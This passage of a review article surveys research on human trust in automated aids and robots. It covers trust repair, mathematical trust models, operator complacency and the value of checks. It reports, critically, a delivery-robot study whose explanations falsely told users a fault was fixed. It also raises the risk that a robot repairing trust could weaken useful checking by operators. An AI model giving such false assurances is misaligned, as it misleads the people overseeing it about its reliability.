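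When trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it, for example by having the robot explain itself. The team can also give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust. When trust is too high, the robot can warn people about its limits. Webb and Hunt propose surveying the team before a mission, estimating trust from behaviour during it and reviewing the estimates afterwards.

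Unlike an apology, handing over control reduces the harm an unreliable machine can do, regardless of how people feel about the machine. Estimating trust from behaviour is riskier. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could start repairing trust when its operator monitors it more closely or overrides it more often. But in the spacecraft experiment, the people who had seen an early failure checked more and made fewer errors later. A robot that responded to such checking by trying to regain its operator's trust might weaken a useful habit.

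Webb and Hunt present a framework without testing it. They draw on an experiment with 22 people that linked changes in trust to how closely a person's movements matched a robot's, but nobody appears to have tried the full framework on a real mission.

No one appears to have tested trust repair beyond a single session. The firefighting game took about 20 minutes and the construction study at most two hours, so we can't tell from either whether the benefit of an explanation or apology lasts until the next shift. Yang and colleagues' memory experiment lasted about half an hour. They note that Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiment ran over three days, but its operators received no apology or explanation after the faults. Naderi and colleagues propose trials of days to weeks on working construction sites to measure how long repaired trust lasts.

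## Can changes in trust be predicted with a model?

Within a single laboratory session, a good model can predict a person's trust ratings up to ten trials ahead with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100. Models are less dependable at predicting reliance, and nobody appears to have tested one over weeks of work. Most models are one of three types. Time-series models calculate trust from its previous value and recent events. The Beta model adds up the aid's successes and failures. Hidden-state models infer trust from what people do with the aid.

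### Time-series models

Lee and Moray published their trust equation in 1992, using ratings from the pasteurisation plant. In the form that Raeth and Reising give, trust on trial t is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust, rated from 1 to 10. F is the size of the fault, from 1 for an average fault of 15 per cent to 4 for one of 35 per cent, and is 0 when nothing is wrong. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible result. The terms work as follows:

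- 0.570 T(t−1) carries 57 per cent of the previous trial's trust into the current one, which gives trust its inertia.
- −0.740 F(t) takes about three-quarters of a point off trust for each step in the size of the current fault.
- +0.296 F(t−1) gives back some of the trust lost to a fault on the previous trial.
- +0.062 P(t) adds about 0.6 points for every ten percentage points of current performance.
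- −0.013 P(t−1) takes back a little of the credit for the previous trial's performance.

If performance stays at 80 per cent, trust settles at about 9.1 without faults. A fault of size 4 that lasts for one trial lowers trust to 6.2, but it returns to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. Trust therefore recovers most of the loss in one trial but takes several more to recover the rest, which may be why researchers have cited the study for both slow and fast recovery. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling to about 5.0. A real fault would normally lower performance too, making the drop deeper and the recovery slower.

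The equation goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. It also sets no upper limit on trust, so at 100 per cent performance, predicted trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10.

Raeth and Reising extended the equation to fighter pilots by adding danger and a longer memory. For a simulated mission with seven failures, they predicted that trust would fall to 14 per cent of its maximum in inexperienced pilots and 19 per cent in experienced ones. No pilots took part, so the difference reflects Raeth and Reising's assumption that inexperienced pilots give more weight to recent events.

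Lee and Moray's later model predicts how much operators use automatic control. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give it as:

use now = φ × previous use + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × personal bias + random variation

Here φ measures how strongly operators stick with what they were already doing. A₁ is the weight of the gap between trust in the automation and confidence in manual control, and A₂ is the weight of a person's general bias towards manual operation. Lee reports that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three controllers, and that it also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults. The fit is close, but it can't be attributed to trust alone, because the equation also includes habit and personal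 bias.

Subtracting self-confidence from trust also discards information, because an operator who rates both at 9 gets the same score as one who rates both at 2. Williams, Yuh and Jain cite evidence that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. They also cite a detection experiment in which people relied on an aid even though they trusted it less than themselves.

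Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, tried to explain the inertia of trust as well as fit it. Their model first updates the operator's belief about what the aid can do, and then moves trust part of the way towards that belief:

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × current belief + random variation

Trust changes slowly when s is small. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference for it, which depends on trust minus self-confidence, passes a threshold. Switching back requires an equally strong preference for manual control, so small changes in trust may have no effect on behaviour.

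How an operator's belief in an aid changes depends on whether the operator can see how well the aid works without using it. Air traffic controllers can judge a radar even if they don't accept its information, but a photocopier's sorting function shows its quality only when someone uses it. With an aid like the sorter, belief drifts back towards its starting value while the aid is off. An operator who began with a high opinion of the aid would gradually regain that opinion after a failure, without seeing the aid work, while one who began with a low opinion would learn nothing that could change that opinion.

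Lee and Moray's equation gives good and bad performance the same weight. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used data from 51 people to build a time-series model in which good and bad performance can affect trust by different amounts. This difference is also central to the Beta model.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Roughly, a stands for the person's good experience of the aid and b for the bad, and their starting values represent what the person expected beforehand. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

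trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds another fixed weight to b. The researchers estimated both weights and the starting values of a and b separately for each participant. For most participants, the failure weight was larger.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. An operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so trust is 8/10, or 0.80. A failure adds 5 to b, and trust falls to 8/15, or 0.53. Each success then adds 1 to a:

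| Successes since the failure | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 18 | 7 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

The first five successes raise trust by 0.12, while the last ten raise it by only 0.08. In general, the number of successes needed to return to an earlier level of trust, T, is:

successes needed = (failure weight / success weight) × T / (1 − T)

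The first part of the formula is the ratio of the two weights, so doubling that ratio doubles the recovery time. The second part makes a high level of trust much harder to regain than a moderate one:

| Failure weight ÷ success weight | Successes to return to 0.80 | Successes to return to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 20 | 95 |
| 10 | 40 | 190 |

More earlier experience makes the drop in trust smaller but does not make full recovery faster. If the operator had started with a = 80 and b = 20, the same failure would have reduced trust only from 0.80 to 0.76, but returning to 0.80 would still have taken 20 successes.

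If the aid's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles. It settles at the aid's reliability if the model gives successes and failures equal weight. If a failure has five times the weight of a success, trust in an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time settles at only 0.79. The operator doesn't necessarily underrate the aid, because a trust rating of 0.79 is not an estimate that the aid will be right 79 per cent of the time.

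In this model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust, so twenty successes and one failure give the same result whether the failure comes first or last. The image-classification experiment by Freel and colleagues fits this on average, since trust ended up nearly the same after an early mistake as after a late one. The model also implies that a second failure reduces trust less than a first one after the same number of successes, as happened in the spacecraft experiment.

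### Different people, different trajectories

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. Most people's ratings moved with the drones' performance and then settled, as the model predicts. The researchers call this group Bayesian decision makers. A second group, the oscillators, gave ratings that swung up and down. The third group, the disbelievers, reported low trust throughout, and four people gave very low ratings on almost every trial.

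The drones' detection reliability was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, an aid is wrong on nearly a third of trials, so constant low trust may be quite reasonable and "disbeliever" is a slightly unfair name. Guo and Yang suggest that a person's type may depend on personal characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust machines. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) takes up the same idea.

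Guo and Yang sorted participants into these types partly by how badly the model predicted their ratings, so some oscillators may have been responding sensibly to things the model omits, such as the difficulty of a trial or the harm an error caused.

Many people's ratings hardly move. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases the estimate did not change. On average, estimates moved about half as far as a Beta model with equal weights predicted, but those that did change moved about as far as predicted.

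When Biswas and colleagues compared several models, "no change" best described 233 of 656 series of ratings. But each series had only ten trials, and in simulations the method correctly identified only 60 per cent of true "no change" series. Participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. Those who never moved it in any of the three tasks ended up with estimates further from the AI's real accuracy than other people's, so they had not simply started with accurate estimates.

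None of the three families easily explains the earlier experiment in which trust kept falling over 300 trials as the aid improved to 100 per cent reliability. In the Beta model, for instance, a run of successes can only raise trust.

### Hidden-state models

A hidden-state model assumes that a person is in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, such as high or low trust. The chance of moving between states depends on the current state and on what has just happened. Researchers estimate those chances from people's choices, so they don't need to ask for trust ratings.

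In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 16 people who completed 60 trials of a simulated hospital task. On each trial, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, and also had to count coloured shapes. The robot succeeded on 75 per cent of its own deliveries. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

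People in the high-trust state let the robot make every simple delivery and 91 per cent of the complex ones. In the low-trust state, the figures were 51 and 46 per cent. The model gives these chances of being in the high-trust state on the next trial:

| Event | Starting from high trust | Starting from low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Robot fails, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
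| Robot fails, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Robot fails, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person steers the robot | 14% | 0% |

Denial was the best message for preserving high trust, and the long explanation was the best for restoring it, but a success by the robot did more than either. The long explanations told participants that someone had fixed the problem or was fixing it. The robot's success rate stayed the same, so any trust they restored was based on a false assurance.

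The differences between messages may not be reliable. With 960 trials, the robot could have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. The gap between denial and the short explanation would then be about three cases.

In this model, distrust also slows the recovery of trust, because the person uses the robot less often. Someone in the low-trust state sends the robot on about half of the trials, it succeeds on three-quarters of those, and each success has a 21 per cent chance of restoring high trust. Ignoring the small effect of the messages, recovery would therefore take about 13 trials on average, compared with about six if the person always sent the robot. Gao and Lee describe the same problem for aids whose quality people can see only by using them.

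More trust did not mean better decisions. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. At 75 per cent reliability, sending the robot on its own earned an average of 12.5 points, so participants who wanted the highest delivery score should always have steered it themselves.

The model's estimate of trust rose with participants' own ratings, which suggests that the hidden state reflects trust. But Mangalindan and colleagues pooled everyone's data and did not report testing the model on new people or later trials. They also interpreted the drop in trust after manual control as a sign that steering was a bad experience. However, the model infers trust from choices, so a decision to steer may only have revealed an earlier loss of trust.

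Williams, Yuh and Jain extended the approach by adding self-confidence as a second hidden state, so that the effect of trust on reliance could vary with self-confidence. They used data from 340 people. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies the approach to a robot that uses its estimate of a person's trust to decide when to ask for help.

### How well do the models predict?

Guo and Yang tested their Beta model by leaving out one person at a time. They estimated typical weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using the left-out person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series approach and 0.139 for a hidden-state model called OPTIMo. The Beta model's error rose to 0.085 when new ratings arrived only every 25 trials.

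The comparison gave the Beta model some advantage, because Guo and Yang removed OPTIMo's data on when people intervened so that all three models had the same information. OPTIMo normally uses that data to help estimate trust. The test also covered only trust ratings, and a model could predict every rating correctly without predicting whether anyone would check the drones' next alert.

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) predicts reliance itself. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with automation they could switch on or off. The automation never made a mistake, but construction zones made the drive harder. The model has separate time-series equations for trust, perceived risk and workload, and predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is high enough, risk is low enough or workload is high enough. The thresholds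 differ from person to person.

The model fitted the ratings of nine of the 16 people well, and for seven of these it also matched their use of the automation more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers re-estimated the model for those seven from the first half of each drive and tested it on the second half. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time for four people, but only 36, 41 and 67 per cent for the other three. For one driver, about five minutes of data were enough to predict all three later decisions to take over. This is promising, but the test covered only a few minutes of driving by people whom the model already fitted. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) also predicts behaviour, such as failing to intervene when the AI does worse than a human would, but only one step ahead.

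The drone, delivery-robot and driving experiments each lasted about an hour. The longest record is in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023. The researchers used conceptual models to interpret changes in trust afterwards, not to forecast what the crews would do.

Predictions over weeks would matter because the models disagree most about long use. If the operator in the Beta example sees 1,000 successes and then a failure, trust falls from 0.998 to 0.993, which the operator would hardly notice. In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount on trial 1,000 as on trial 10. Both models count trials and ignore the time between them, so they predict no change in trust over a month's leave.

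## Do operators check less the longer an aid works without error?

Operators often check less the longer an aid works without error, though mainly when they have other work to do at the same time. In several experiments, people with more than one task became worse at catching an aid's failures as they gained experience with it. When monitoring was their only task, researchers found little or no decline that they could attribute to the aid. Some operators who skipped no checks also missed failures, because they saw the readings that contradicted the aid but still followed its advice.

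### Three tasks at once

The best-known evidence comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, in which 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

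For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, at either about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent of malfunctions detected. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught only 33 per cent of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with 82 per cent among those with changing reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

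In another experiment with the same simulation, monitoring was the only task. Participants caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

The 1993 experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability and had no group whose aid worked without error, though researchers often cite it as proof that success breeds complacency. Even the better version of the constant routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so participants had plenty of opportunity to learn that it needed watching. A plausible explanation is that a steady aid lets people settle into a routine of their own, while an aid whose reliability visibly changes keeps disrupting it.

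Operators do seem to monitor an aid somewhat better when it is less reliable. In another 1993 study, by May and colleagues, people caught more of an aid's failures when it failed more often. But even with an unreliable aid, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

In 1997, two groups of researchers moved the system gauges for the automated task to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking. Participants still missed failures, so where they looked apparently did not fully explain why.

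### One failure after a long good run

Experiments with frequent failures are a poor model of an aid that fails once a month, so Molloy and Parasuraman ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. People may have been checking less after a period without errors, but the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring, could produce the same result.

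*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers tested whether participants could catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was also worse when the system was more reliable or the display was harder to interpret. A decline that continues from one session to the next is harder to attribute to tiredness, so this is probably the best laboratory evidence that experience itself reduces checking. However, three sessions give operators much less experience than a year in a job.

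An earlier experiment, Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), had found no such problem. The two researchers worked at the medical institute of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to give controllers more automated help. They had expected people with an aid to search less as a session went on, and to miss more of what the aid missed.

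In the study, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which happened 24 times. Half had an aid that alerted them, and the other half compared the altitudes themselves. The aid missed two of the 24 occasions, one about 15 minutes in and one near the end. The researchers had told participants that it would probably miss a few, and that acting as its backup was an important part of the job.

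| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the early event | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time to catch it | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Caught the late event | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to catch it | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

People with the aid caught 35 of the 40 events it missed, and people without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. The aided group was significantly slower only at the early event. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that complacency might not be a serious problem over short periods.

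The response times are slightly less reassuring. The aided group's times hardly changed between the two events. The difference between the groups disappeared because the unaided group became much slower, as people usually do after two hours of comparing numbers on a screen. People with the aid were about as slow after 15 minutes as people without it were after two hours. However, a few very slow responses raised the early average a lot, and the aid had given only a few correct alerts by then, so a long run of correct alerts can't explain the delay.

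The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The aid could have lowered detection of the late event by 20 percentage points or more without a comparison of 20 people per group reliably showing it.

The usual explanation for the different results is workload. Thackray and Touchstone's participants had some responses to make, but almost everything they did concerned the same aircraft on the same screen, and they did not also have to fly an aeroplane. This explanation fits the later finding that constant reliability did no harm when monitoring was the only task. The instructions may have mattered too, since participants knew that catching the aid's misses was part of their job. Thackray and Touchstone thought a definite answer might require long field studies with infrequent, deliberate failures.

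### Pilots and controllers

Studies published in 1998 and 2001 found complacency among experienced operators as well as novices. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they worked without an aid. Those who missed it had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the traffic.

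Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wings or tail. The pilots made more correct decisions with an aid than without one when its information was correct. They did worse than without an aid when the information was wrong, mostly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Rovira and colleagues similarly found that wrong advice in a simulated command task did the most damage when it specified a single best decision.

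Professionals may also keep using an aid that is plainly failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments by Victor Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target. They could hand the sorting over to an aid. Students used it no less after it had failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept it on the whole time it was failing. These pilots relied on the aid but did not necessarily stop checking it, as some may have watched it closely.

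Evidence from real flights suggests that distraction causes more monitoring failures than over-reliance on automation does. Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents in which someone had lost track of the situation, all reported by aviation staff to a confidential US safety database between 1986 and 1992. According to Gawron, the most common error was failing to monitor something, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. People who report their own incidents may prefer to say that they were busy, but the pattern is consistent with the experiments, in which monitoring suffered most when people had something else to do.

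### How skipped checks could become a habit

Manzey and colleagues explain the recovery of trust with a feedback loop that could also explain complacency. Each time an operator skips a check and no harm follows, the next check becomes easier to skip. Other researchers have called this learned carelessness.

The loop should be stronger with a more reliable aid, because skipping a check is less likely to have bad consequences for the operator. Suppose an air-defence operator accepts 20 labels in a row without checking. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 per cent. If it is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance is about 90 per cent. The operator may not learn even from a wrong label if its consequences appear after the watch or in another unit.

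Experiments have found only part of this loop. The clearest test is Experiment 1 by Manzey and colleagues, which used the same simulated spacecraft as the experiment on early failures. Fifty-six engineering students worked for five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three groups had an aid in the middle three blocks. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

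Over the three blocks, participants looked at fewer readings, dropping only those that were useful but not essential. They continued to open about 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, with no significant change over time. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible, since participants saved effort without making their diagnoses less secure. In Experiment 2, the group that saw 20 correct diagnoses was no more likely to follow a wrong one than the group that saw five.

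Participants skipped more checks when checking took more work. They made 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex, where checking also required them to intervene in the system. The group whose aid carried out repairs by itself skipped the most checks on complex faults. This group usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions, perhaps because they no longer had to operate the controls for anything else.

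### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Although participants did a lot of checking, 18 of the 42 with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 without an aid got the same fault wrong.

Seven of the 18 had not opened every reading they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, including those that contradicted the aid, and so had met the task's strict standard for complete checking.

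The software also recorded how long participants spent on each reading. While the aid was right, participants who later followed its wrong diagnosis took about as long as everyone else. When the wrong diagnosis came, those who caught it slowed down sharply, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the second group still checked the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they showed. They think it unlikely that these participants saw the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, because the readings were unequivocal and the participants were well trained.

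The times alone can't prove this. Someone who spots a contradiction will naturally go back over the numbers, so the extra time may result from noticing the contradiction rather than cause it. The failures of recall in Experiment 2 are stronger evidence. Similarly, pilots in a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens looked at the display that showed their autopilot's mode and then acted as if it were in a different one.

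Over a long period, a log of clicks or eye movements could therefore show a perfect record while the checks gradually lost their value.

### Is the first failure the worst?

If people become careless when an aid works without error, its first failure should be the most dangerous, and later failures should do less harm. Some results fit this first-failure effect. Merlo and colleagues reported it in a target-search task in 2000, and Experiment 2 of the spacecraft study also suggests it, though from only 11 errors.

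But one failure evidently does not make everyone vigilant from then on. Thackray and Touchstone's aided group took nearly as long to detect the second failure as the first, and all five of its misses came at the second. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation faced repeated failures, and those whose automation had constant reliability still missed two-thirds of them.

First failures are hard to study partly because they differ from later ones in several ways. The first failure is the least expected, but it also comes when the operator is least practised and least tired. The spacecraft experiment offers a cleaner comparison because both groups met the critical error at the same point in the session. Most studies also get only one observation from each person, because each person has only one first failure.

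How much a failure harms performance also depends on the kind of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people several trials with an aid that worked perfectly in a process-control simulation. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. Operators know they have a diagnosis to make when the aid disappears, whereas wrong advice looks the same as the correct advice that came before it.

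Wickens and colleagues treat the effect of missing advice as complacency and the effect of wrong advice as automation bias. The spacecraft results don't fit this division neatly, because seven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in Experiment 1 had checked it incompletely. Whichever term is used, a test that only switches the aid off will probably underestimate how badly operators cope when its advice is wrong.

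### Trust ratings and missed failures

Trust questionnaires may not identify the operators who are about to miss something. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring became worse as the system became more reliable, but reliability could have caused both changes separately. The result therefore doesn't show that the people who trusted the system most were the ones who missed its failure. In the spacecraft simulation, trust ratings recovered after an early failure while checking did not change.

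Scales that measure a general tendency to complacency have had some success. Gawron describes a 2001 study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students the Complacency Potential Rating Scale and then a simulation with one automated and two manual tasks. Students who scored above the middle of the group did worse at monitoring the automation, but they also did worse at the manual tracking task. If they had neglected the automation because they trusted it, they should have had more attention left for tracking and done at least as well at it as the others.

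Their scores also correlated strongly with how easily they became bored (0.60) and how often they had everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71). The scale may therefore identify people who have trouble concentrating on anything. That could still be useful to an employer, but it is little help in predicting how a particular person's checking will change after six months with a particular aid.

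### When is it reasonable not to check?

Neville Moray, who had worked on the milk plant studies, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that much of what researchers call complacency may be good judgement. Operators cannot watch everything at once, so checking an aid that hardly ever fails takes attention from something that needs it more. Even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove carelessness.

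The argument comes down to a simple comparison. A check is worth making if:

chance that the aid is wrong × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check

Suppose that the loss from acting on a wrong label equals the cost of 500 checks. Checking then pays only if the aid is wrong more often than once in 500 labels:

| Aid's reliability | Errors | Average loss prevented by one check, in checks | Worth checking? |
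|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 25 | Yes |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 5 | Yes |
| 99.8% | 1 in 500 | 1 | Makes no difference |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | No |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | No |

On these figures, an operator is right to stop checking an aid that is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, but will then miss every error it makes. An investigator who sees only a missed error could easily call the operator complacent.

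The calculation assumes that a check always reveals an error, but many people in the spacecraft simulation looked without noticing the error. If a check catches only half of the errors, it is worthwhile only when the aid gets more than one label in 250 wrong. Careless checking can therefore make it rational to check even less, although improving the checks would be better.

The operator also has to know how often the aid is wrong, and a run of correct labels is weaker evidence of this than it feels. To be 95 per cent sure that an aid is wrong less than once in 500 labels, an operator would need to see about 1,500 correct labels in a row, which would take seven and a half watches at 200 tracks a watch. The labels count only if the operator finds out that they were correct, which usually means checking them. An operator who stops checking after two good watches therefore has too little evidence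 to justify stopping, and will usually gather no more.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends most on how large the loss from an error would be. At 20 seconds each, 500 checks take less than three hours, and a friendly aircraft and its crew are worth far more than that. If the loss is equivalent to a million checks, checking is worthwhile unless fewer than one in a million of the aid's labels are wrong, and few aids could be that accurate. Operators can then reasonably skip a check only when they lack time. With 40 tracks on the screen, something may happen to the other 39 while the operator checks one, so the operator should start with those where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

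The operator makes the effort of every check, while other people bear most of the loss from an error. An operator who considers mainly their own effort will check less than the organisation would like, and both may be reasoning correctly from the effort and losses they each consider.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the rational argument to actual behaviour by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. According to the model, the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This is consistent with the formula, because a change in reliability matters only if it crosses the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. An automated routine that misses one malfunction in eight is probably far from that point.

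When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than people with other kinds of automation. So the argument that operators were simply being efficient does not seem to hold for those experiments. It is still a good argument when an aid fails very rarely and a failure does limited harm.

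### Is complacency a useful concept?

A more radical objection is that the word "complacency" explains nothing. The US aviation safety database mentioned earlier, as quoted by Gawron, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Calling someone complacent is therefore a claim about their state of mind, and investigators normally make it after an accident, when they know what the person should have noticed. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for accident investigators, raises the question of whether the term has become a convenient label for those in a hurry. It cites Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal.

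Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has pressed this objection hardest. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a notion from popular psychology that replaces one label with another. It sounds like an explanation because everyone recognises it from experience, but it does not say what went on in the operator's mind, and no observation could prove it wrong. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker calls complacency "nonsense" and repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning about circular reasoning. An investigator says that a crew lost track of the situation because they were complacent, then gives the fact that they lost track as the evidence of their complacency.

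This criticism is hard to rebut when applied to accident reports. If the accident is the only evidence of complacency, calling the operator complacent just assigns blame. But Moray and Inagaki's position is less sweeping than "nonsense" suggests. They objected to inferring complacency from missed failures, and proposed comparing an operator's monitoring with the best possible monitoring, which would still allow complacency to be measured.

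The spacecraft researchers took up that proposal. They counted how many of the necessary readings participants opened while the aid was still right. This measure avoids Flach's circularity because it doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong. It also separates how much people checked from whether they made an error, since 11 people checked everything and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Under a circular definition, those 11 would have counted as complacent.

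Nor is the claim immune to evidence. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that an aid would make people less alert and did not find it.

Complacency is easier to judge in the laboratory than in the field, because judging it requires a standard for how much checking is enough. The designers of a simulated spacecraft with nine possible faults know exactly which readings confirm each one. On a ship's bridge or in an air-defence unit, experts may disagree about how much checking is enough, and standing orders may require more than anyone has time to do. Without an agreed standard, it is better to report what operators checked and what they missed, without calling them complacent.

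### Training and other countermeasures

Telling people that an aid can fail is not always enough to stop them from following its mistakes. Everyone in the spacecraft experiments received that warning, but in Experiment 1 more than 40 per cent of those with an aid still followed its one wrong diagnosis.

Letting people experience an aid's failures during training seems to work better than only telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people and an earlier version of the simulation. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses while they were learning to use it, and the others heard only that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, but still did not check everything. Across the whole experiment, about one person in five followed a wrong diagnosis.

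This is promising for such a simple intervention, but nobody has established how long the effect lasts. Experiment 2 followed people for about two hours after the early failure. If skipping checks without consequence does lead operators to skip more, months of correct advice could undo the effect, and operators might need to experience failures again at intervals. The failures in training also need to resemble those at work. An operator who has only practised with an aid that stops giving advice may be no better prepared for one that gives wrong advice, which Wickens and colleagues found to be more harmful.

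Another approach is to give the automated task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested returning the task at a preset time and returning it only if the operator's monitoring had become poor. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation. Doing the task by hand presumably reminds people what normal readings look like and interrupts a long run in which they have had no reason to check. The drawback is extra work, which may come at a bad time.

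Designers can also make the aid indicate when its advice is less certain, as Wickens and colleagues recommend, so that operators can focus their checks on the doubtful cases. This helps only if the aid reports low confidence when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in a wrong label, it would steer the operator away from checking that label.

Manzey and colleagues favour aids that suggest actions but leave the operator to carry them out. In Experiment 1, people with such an aid checked complex faults more thoroughly than those whose aid did the repairs, and controlled the damaged system better once the aid was gone. But seven of the 14 people whose aid only suggested actions followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with five of the 14 whose aid did the repairs.

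## What happens to attention on long watches when an aid cues the operator?

Operators on a long watch usually begin to miss rare targets within the first half-hour. In a 40-minute laboratory task, perfectly reliable cues prevented this decline, while less reliable cues only reduced it. Cues may make operators worse at finding targets the aid does not mark, but the evidence is mixed.

### Mackworth's clock

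In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators watched their screens for small blips during long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and they missed more as a flight went on. Lack of effort was probably not the cause. The psychologist Joel Warm points out in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) that people searching for submarines in that war were highly motivated, but their attention still declined sharply.

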